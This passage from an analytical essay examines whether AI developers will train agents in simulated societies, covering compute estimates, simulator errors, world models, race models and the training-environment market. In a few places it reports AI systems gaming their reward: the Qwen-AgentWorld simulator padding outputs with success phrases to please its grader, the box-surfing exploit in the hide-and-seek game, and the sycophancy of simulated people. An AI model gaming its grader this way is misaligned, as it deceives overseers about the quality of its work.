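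By contrast, the lifetime figure is probably too low, because 10²⁴ FLOP covers what a brain learns after birth but not the evolution that produced it. Human inventions also tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For reasons like these, Cotra raised the estimate to about 10²⁸ FLOP, but she still gave this approach only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast.

Barnett and colleagues put a large pretraining run at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and the largest runs have probably grown since. That is 600 times Cotra's estimate of the compute in a human lifetime. Anyone who wants to raise an agent like a child is therefore held back more by the lack of a design that learns as efficiently as a child does than by a lack of compute.

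Rerunning evolution would take well over a hundred trillion such runs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Even if effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would take another 14 years to get from 6 × 10²⁶ to 10⁴¹. It is also unclear whether algorithms that reduce the compute needed to train language models would help simulate evolution.

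### A thousand agents for ten years

A society of language-model agents starts from human text, so it can skip both evolution and childhood. Suppose it has 1,000 agents, each producing a million tokens a day, and the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. A model performs about two operations per active weight, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The society then needs

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day

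and, over the 3,650 days of ten simulated years, about 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Project | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Ten years of the society | 7 × 10²³ |
| One human lifetime (Cotra) | 10²⁴ |
| Large pretraining run, 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| All of evolution (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |

The society would use about one eight-hundredth as much compute as the pretraining run. But this estimate leaves out a lot, starting with what the agents read. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, measured an agent doing office tasks on a simulated computer. It wrote about 21,000 tokens per task but read 4.1 million, because it called the model about 80 times, each time with a long stretch of text. At that ratio of reading to writing, ten years of the society would take about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter of the pretraining run. Developers can avoid much of this computation, but probably not all of it, by storing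 the results of earlier reading.

Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it, so training on everything the agents wrote would raise the original figure to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The simulated world, grading, and societies that produced nothing useful would add to this total. A hundred attempts at the original figure would take 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still within a leading laboratory's budget.

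Time may be a bigger obstacle than compute. At 100 tokens a second, an agent that writes a million tokens per simulated day needs nearly three hours to get through each day. The society could therefore run at most about nine times faster than real time, and ten simulated years would take about 14 months, or longer if agents often had to wait for one another.

### How simulators mislead

A simulation needs little compute mainly because it leaves things out. Gigaflow, for instance, kept the compute needed for driving practice low partly by not simulating cameras. The sim-to-real gap appears when an agent's skill depends on something the simulator left out or got wrong. For example, a robot may learn to push a cup with exactly the force that suits the simulator's value for friction, then knock over a real cup.

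Developers can make the simulator more accurate, but Winfield, who has spent years writing and using simulators, thinks each additional 1 per cent of accuracy raises the cost by far more than 1 per cent. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, developers should focus on the details that decide whether a task succeeds.

Training makes a simulator's errors more harmful because it searches for whatever scores well. Suppose a simulator's scores for a robot's possible movements are off by up to ten points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The errors may cancel out over all movements, but training keeps the movements with the highest scores, which tend to be the ones scored too high. A longer search finds bigger errors. The box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game exploited one such error and would be useless on a real floor.

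A common remedy is to randomise the simulator by changing the friction, the weight of the objects, the lighting or the delay before a motor responds in each practice run. An agent can't rely on a wrong value for friction if the value keeps changing, so it has to find a way of moving that works across the whole range, or work out the current value from what happens when it pushes something. The developers then only need a range that includes the real value.

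Varying a simulator's settings during training helps only with the things developers thought to vary. If the simulator models a cable as a stiff rod, changing the rod's weight won't teach a robot how a cable bends. Varying the settings too widely can also make an agent overcautious, because it learns to prepare for conditions it will rarely meet.

World Labs is a company that builds models of three-dimensional worlds. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes how engineers record a real task, such as two robot arms packing a box, and rebuild it as a simulation. They can run the same movements on the real robots and in the simulation and compare the results. They then randomise the objects' appearance and arrangement, the clutter, the physics, the robot's state and the camera angle to get thousands of versions.

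The company says robots trained entirely in these simulations learned complex tasks and worked reliably for hours. It also says tests in simulation predicted which control programs would do better on real robots, and where they would fail. These are early results from a company describing its own product. Its claim of "zero real-world training data" needs qualifying, because each simulation is built from measurements and demonstrations of the real task. The method can save a lot of practice on real hardware, but someone still has to record each new kind of task.

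### Worlds that a model predicts

Developers can also train a *world model*, which predicts how an environment will respond to an action and can stand in for that environment. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, turns a description or an image into a three-dimensional world that a user can explore with a keyboard and mouse. If such models were accurate enough, developers would not have to program each world by hand.

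Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) put an agent into these generated worlds. The agent is a Gemini model trained further on video games and a few research environments. It sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Gemini models without this further training completed only 3 to 7 per cent of the game tasks, so they hadn't learned to act in such worlds from pretraining. SIMA 2 could also find its way to particular places in realistic streets and landscapes generated by Genie 3, though it hadn't trained in them. That is encouraging, but the demonstration was informal, mostly tested navigation, and only moved the agent from one kind of simulation to another, so it doesn't show how well the agent would control a robot.

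The researchers also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it hadn't trained on. A Gemini model scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, its scores rose steadily until they passed 50, the threshold for success. Gemini can also propose the tasks, and the paper describes self-improvement in worlds generated by Genie 3. This comes close to Clune's idea of generating the worlds as well as the agents. But the world, the tasks and the scores would then all come from learned models, and a mistake in any of them could distort the training.

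### A language model that imitates software

Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, built a world model for software. It imitates seven kinds of environment: command lines, programming projects, web search, online tools, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. An agent gives a command, and the model writes what the real system would have returned:

ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁ … oₜ, a₁ … aₜ)

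Here *c* describes the environment, the *o*'s are the results so far, the *a*'s are the agent's actions, and ô is the predicted next result. For example, if the agent runs a program that needs too much memory, the model should produce the right error message.

It is good at this by current standards, but far from perfect. Zuo and colleagues used another model to compare its predictions with real results at 2,170 points in recorded sessions. The larger version scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 on 58.3. On web search it scored only 37.8, still the best of any model tested. A model can learn how a command line behaves, but search results depend on the current contents of web pages, which training can't fully cover.

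During training, the simulator also learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores from the grading model without making the simulation more accurate. The researchers limited this by using programs to check some of the answers and by specifying in the grader's instructions which parts had to match exactly.

Zuo and colleagues report that agents trained in such simulations can surpass agents trained in real environments alone. The direct comparison behind this claim covers only one model, the first 60 training steps and one benchmark, WideSearch, which tests how well agents collect information from the web. The model scored 34.0 before training, 45.6 after training with a live search engine and 50.3 after training with the simulator.

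The simulator probably worked better because it was more demanding, not because it was more realistic. It made up facts, such as the best-selling smartphones of 2029, so the agent couldn't answer from memory. Its search results also gave only part of each answer, so the agent learned to open more full pages, going from an average of 2.5 per task to 4.0. With the live search engine, the average fell to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough. To find out whether simulation itself helped, researchers could train another agent on a live search engine with shortened results. They would also need to train for longer, since one method may only have been faster at the start.

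Two tests of agents that use online tools also show how much depended on the instructions the simulator received.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulator with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The control instructions specified which errors the simulator should introduce, what it should withhold and what would count as success. The researchers wrote them using records of agents that had completed tasks in real environments. The simulation therefore extended real experience but still depended on it.

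Zuo and colleagues recommend their simulator for its variety and control, and say explicitly that the aim is not to save money. A large model may well use more compute to write out the result of a simple command than a computer would use to run it. In the thousand-agent society, a simulated world of this kind would add its own tokens to those the agents use.

They also found that training a world model can produce a better agent without simulated practice. A model trained only to predict how environments respond rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on a test of command-line work, evidently because anticipating the results of actions helps a model choose between them.

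A model that improvises each reply can also contradict itself, for example by listing a file that the agent has deleted. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a system that stores the current state of the environment, what it has already shown the agent, and rules drawn from records of real sessions. The model must check these before it answers and cite what it relied on. This should make the simulated world more consistent if the records cover what the agent does.

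### Writing the programs instead

Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having language models write working programs, which store their own files and records. They built simulated computers for 36 invented people, with copies of 15 websites, eight other services, and files that accumulate from day to day. In one task, an audio-visual technician needs a surge protector for a sports bar. The agent has to find the client's approval in a chat, compare a stock list with a specification sheet, and then choose between two products that differ only in their photographs.

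Generated tasks can easily be impossible or wrongly graded, so the system has agents attempt each one six times, three times with hints. It keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds, no more than two of the three attempts without hints succeed, and a checking program and two AI judges agree about all six. It then tells one judge that its verdict was wrong, and rejects the task if the judge changes its verdict. This process is thorough but takes a lot of compute. The model that created the tasks read an average of about 70 million tokens per task.

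The project produced 341 tasks. Wang and colleagues trained two models on most of them and tested the models on eight outside benchmarks. The larger model, with 35 billion weights, raised its average score from 42.8 to 53.4, and the smaller, with 4 billion, from 21.8 to 30.0. On a benchmark that uses live websites, the larger model rose from 69.6 to 80.8 per cent, which is evidence that skills learned in invented software can carry over to the real web.

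It is weaker evidence that such worlds can take AI beyond what it can already do. Before practising, both models imitated 100 solutions by a stronger model. Without that step, the larger model's average reached only 48.1, so about half of the gain depended on it. Training brought no clear gain on the quarter of outside tasks that leading models found hardest. GPT-6 Astra solved only about 60 per cent of the tasks in a test set from these worlds, so a leading model could still have something to learn from them. But nobody has yet shown that practising on them would improve such a model.

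### Simulated people

Developers can often simulate software by copying it exactly, and they can at least base simulated robots on the known laws of physics. They have no such starting point for simulating people, and a simulated person is also harder to check. Developers can test a simulated command line by typing the same command into a real one, but they can't cleanly compare how one customer responds to two different offers, because hearing the first may affect the response to the second.

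Records of past conversations help simulate people's reactions, but only to behaviour they have already met. If an agent invents a new way to negotiate, no record shows how people will react to it. A simulator of people is therefore least reliable when an agent does something new, which is what supporters of agent societies hope agents will do. Mistakes in simulated people are also harder to notice than an error such as a missing file, because a customer could reasonably reply in many different ways.

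Language models can play the people in a simulation, and their training data includes a great deal about human behaviour. But they also tend to agree with what they are told, a tendency Wang and colleagues tested for in their judge. If simulated customers are too agreeable, training will reward an agent for being pushy, and real customers may walk away. Randomising the customers' personalities doesn't help much if one model plays them all and gives in too easily every time.

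Developers could test simulated people much as World Labs tests simulated robots. They would rank several agents by how well they negotiate in the simulation, then have the same agents negotiate with human volunteers and see whether the ranking holds. They would have to repeat the test as the agents improved, because new tactics could expose errors in the simulation that earlier agents never encountered. A society that only proves theorems doesn't need this test, since a proof checker can verify its proofs however its members behave. But an agent that is supposed to manage a team or sell a product needs practice with people. So far, getting that practice from real people is slow, and it is hard to trust simulated people as a substitute.

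## Does competition push developers towards this route?

A developer who doubts that simulated societies are worthwhile might still build one for fear that a rival will do it first. If a training method speeds up progress, the first developer to use it gains an advantage. Rivals can't go without that advantage for long, so they adopt the method too. Eventually everyone uses it, even if they would all have preferred that nobody did. Clune uses the same reasoning to warn about ruthlessly competitive worlds.

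This argument assumes that developers are racing and that the method would help them win. There is much more evidence that they are racing than that the method would help. If training in a simulated society turns out to be slower than ordinary training, more competition will push developers away from it.

### A race that leaves both sides worse off

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success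 at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, so that each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. Neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Suppose first that they can choose only between full precautions and a safety level of 0.8. The model's rules then give these expected payoffs:

| | B takes full precautions | B cuts to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
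| A takes full precautions | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.32, B 0.54 |
| A cuts to 0.8 | A 0.54, B 0.32 | A 0.40, B 0.40 |

If only A cuts its precautions, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 68 per cent, so it gets 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.54, instead of 0.50. Each developer does better by cutting, whatever the other does. So both cut, and each gets 0.40 instead of 0.50.

They also have no reason to stop at 0.8. If n teams can choose any level, they keep undercutting one another until they reach

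s = µ/(en)

or take full precautions if µ is at least as large as en. The two teams here end up at s = 0.5, with an even chance of disaster and an expected payoff of only 0.25 each. Five such teams would end up at 0.2. Two teams with half the enmity would take full precautions. More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams in the example each know their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds.

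The same reasoning applies to training methods if a low s means using a fast but risky method. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race. With µ = 2, the two teams would take full precautions because a shortcut would gain them too little. The dilemma therefore arises only with methods that bring a substantial gain, and nobody has shown that agent societies would bring one.

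The model also assumes a single race with one winner. AI companies sell products year after year, and several can do well at once, which is more like a race with low enmity. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines how the pressure in a race between two states depends on their technical knowledge, their enmity and how much performance they lose by being safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could avoid the bad outcome by building trust, merging their projects or agreeing to hold back.

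### Whether developers have a choice

The founders of Mechanize make a much stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides. As evidence, they note that two inventors on different continents independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and that Spain and the Aztec empire both had irrigated farming, currency and bureaucracies, although their civilisations had developed separately for over 10,000 years.

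On this view, countries could restrict nuclear power because it has good substitutes, but many built nuclear weapons because nothing else is comparable. Barnett and colleagues argue that human cloning, an apparent counterexample, has gone undeveloped despite being feasible for about a generation because it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They conclude that AI able to replace human workers is inevitable, and that people can choose only whether to hasten it.

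In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that societies often leave useful technologies unused. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, although people could have pushed carts. Governments and investors also supported renewable energy long before it could compete with coal, and so changed which technology became cheap. Drago also objects that nobody could prove the theory wrong, because its supporters can always say that a neglected technology offered no decisive advantage.

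This is a fair criticism of the theory as a law of history. The example of the wheel is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about AI, because the Aztecs had no neighbours who were gaining an advantage from carts. But a determinist needn't want to hurry. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a form of technological determinism and treats it as a reason for concern, since governments that no longer need their citizens' labour may not treat them well.

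Neither side's argument shows how developers will train AI. In 1880, someone who believed in technological destiny might have predicted cheap aluminium, but not the process that would produce it. The theory may count slightly against agent societies. Barnett and colleagues expect inventions to appear soon after they become possible, and developers have been able to run simulated towns of language-model agents since 2023, but companies have mostly sold other things since then. However, agent societies may still lack something important, such as a better way to learn from long histories.

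### What developers pay for

By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 companies that sold training environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees. The prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews, except the price of the simple website copy, which comes from Kourabi and Patel.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
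| High-quality copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

Much of the premium for exclusive use may reflect the supplier's lost sales rather than fierce rivalry between laboratories. A supplier that could sell the same environment to four or five laboratories has to charge a single buyer four or five times as much to earn the same amount. Still, a laboratory that pays the premium must think that keeping the environment from its rivals is worth several times the ordinary price.

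Signs of rivalry are clearer in how laboratories buy data. Scale AI was once one of the largest data suppliers. Kourabi and Patel report that after Meta absorbed most of the company, several laboratories largely stopped buying from it because they didn't want Meta to find out which data they needed most.

The largest reported budget is Anthropic's. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task, so training on them would cost even more: $1.2 billion for 500,000 tasks and $12 billion for 5 million.

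For comparison, Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. Environments are therefore a fairly small expense for a leading laboratory. But a bad environment can waste more money in compute than it cost to buy.

Figures from later in 2026, mostly the companies' own, suggest that the market has kept growing. Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, describes Ooak, a Paris company that turns other companies' emails, chats and project files into simulated workplaces. Ooak grew from three people in June to about 30 by December, and its revenue over the last two months was equivalent to more than $100 million a year. Halluminate, which sells environments for financial work, has nine people and annualized revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. Its chief executive told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person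 Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that four of the top five American laboratories with closed models are paying customers.

Investors and larger suppliers are also spending. Plato, which pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations, raised $16 million in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). The training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in twelve months on company data for training agents, with financing from Citi and Hercules (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). Mercor, an established data supplier, bought the environment builder Deeptune in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

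Chinese developers have disclosed less about their spending, but they also appear to be investing in graded tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, and that the infrastructure behind the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 environments at once. They believe that the American supplier Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper domestic suppliers. In January they considered most Chinese laboratories to be at an early stage, with Alibaba's Qwen team using only about 5 per cent as much compute for later training as for pretraining.

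### What competition rewards

Buyers mostly want environments for coding and, increasingly, for office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories focus on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". An open-ended society does poorly on both criteria because its developers can't say in advance which skills it will produce or how to score them.

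The value of a set of tasks can also be tested quickly. Before Ooak recommends some records to a laboratory, it can train a small model on them and check whether the model's scores improve. To test a society in the same way, a developer would have to wait while several generations of agents built on each other's work. Competition may therefore favour methods with quick, measurable returns over methods with larger but slower ones, and could lead a developer to neglect agent societies even if it believed in them.

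However, sales figures leave out the environments that laboratories build themselves. Barber and Denain found that laboratories were building more of these, partly to keep their priorities secret. A laboratory could run a society of its own models without any supplier knowing, and the project would probably become public only if the laboratory described it or released a model that had benefited from it.

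Some of the tasks on sale are also becoming broader. Kourabi and Patel describe coding environments in which someone messages the model halfway through its work to request a change. In one of Halluminate's tests, an agent has to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings, while the terms of the deal keep changing. The best of seven leading models averaged 51 per cent on the company's 88 tasks. If suppliers add simulated colleagues to such tasks, developers might gradually arrive at something like an agent society.

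The need for ever harder tasks gives developers another reason to reconsider societies. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that its environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful for training leading models, or grow 8 to 16 times more complex over two years. If human designers can't keep up, a society whose agents actually set each other useful problems would become much more attractive to buyers.

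Demand could also fall. Some people in the industry already talk of a bubble among data suppliers, and Shao notes that a laboratory would need fewer examples of a task if its models could apply what they had learned from related tasks. Strong sales are therefore evidence that skills don't yet carry over very far, but only weak evidence, because laboratories might equally be buying data because each new field is valuable enough to justify its own.

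### Money for other approaches

Investors have put large sums into approaches that don't depend on office tasks. In June 2026, General Intuition was raising $300 million at a $2 billion valuation to train agents on video game clips (Dina, 2026, *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*). It had turned down a $500 million offer from OpenAI for its video data. Investors evidently think experience in games can be valuable. But the company's main asset is an enormous collection of recordings, which fits the sceptics' view that developers should learn from what people have already done.

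Self-improving AI has attracted more money. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* explains that Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, left to found Discovery Loop, which plans to automate research, beginning with improvements to its own AI architectures. The company has raised $1.2 billion in its first round, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. That is more than sixty times Plato's total funding. Another company, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a similar purpose.

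These companies show that the market rewards more than narrow tasks. Their plans partly resemble Clune's, since he wanted AI systems to design network architectures and learning methods as well as environments. A large group of research agents that built on one another's results could loosely count as a society. But its discoveries would come from experiments on real AI systems, and the agents wouldn't have to compete for food or live through a simulated history. If automated research works well, it could make simulated societies unnecessary or find a way to make them useful.

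### What could slow the race

The race shows few signs of easing. In late October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the document the company had filed to sell shares to the public. He puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. By his reading, the company will slow its development only if the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve AI that improves itself. This reasoning is very close to that of the race model. But the method Anthropic considers essential is automated AI research, so the filing is not evidence of a race to build agent societies.

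Poor quality, such as the buggy website copies that Barber and Denain heard about, limits the use of environments more than price does. Owners of popular software can also make it harder for others to build realistic copies. According to Kourabi and Patel, Google has tightened its limits on automated access to products such as Gmail. Google doesn't have this problem, because it owns the software and knows how people use it. If such restrictions spread, they would give the largest software companies an advantage in simulating office work, but they would matter much less for simulating a society of agents in an invented world.

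In 2026, leaders of AI companies also spoke in favour of slowing down. In the race model, both teams do better if both hold back. But an antitrust suit followed the leaders' statements, and fear of more lawsuits may discourage rivals from agreeing to slow down. Governments can require limits that companies can't safely agree on among themselves, but the commitments that AI companies made to the White House that year don't oblige them to give up any training method.

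A slowdown wouldn't affect all methods equally. If it limited compute, developers would favour whichever method made the most progress per unit of compute. If it limited the release of new models but not the research behind them, laboratories would have more time for slow projects, and a long-running simulated society would be easier to justify than it is now.
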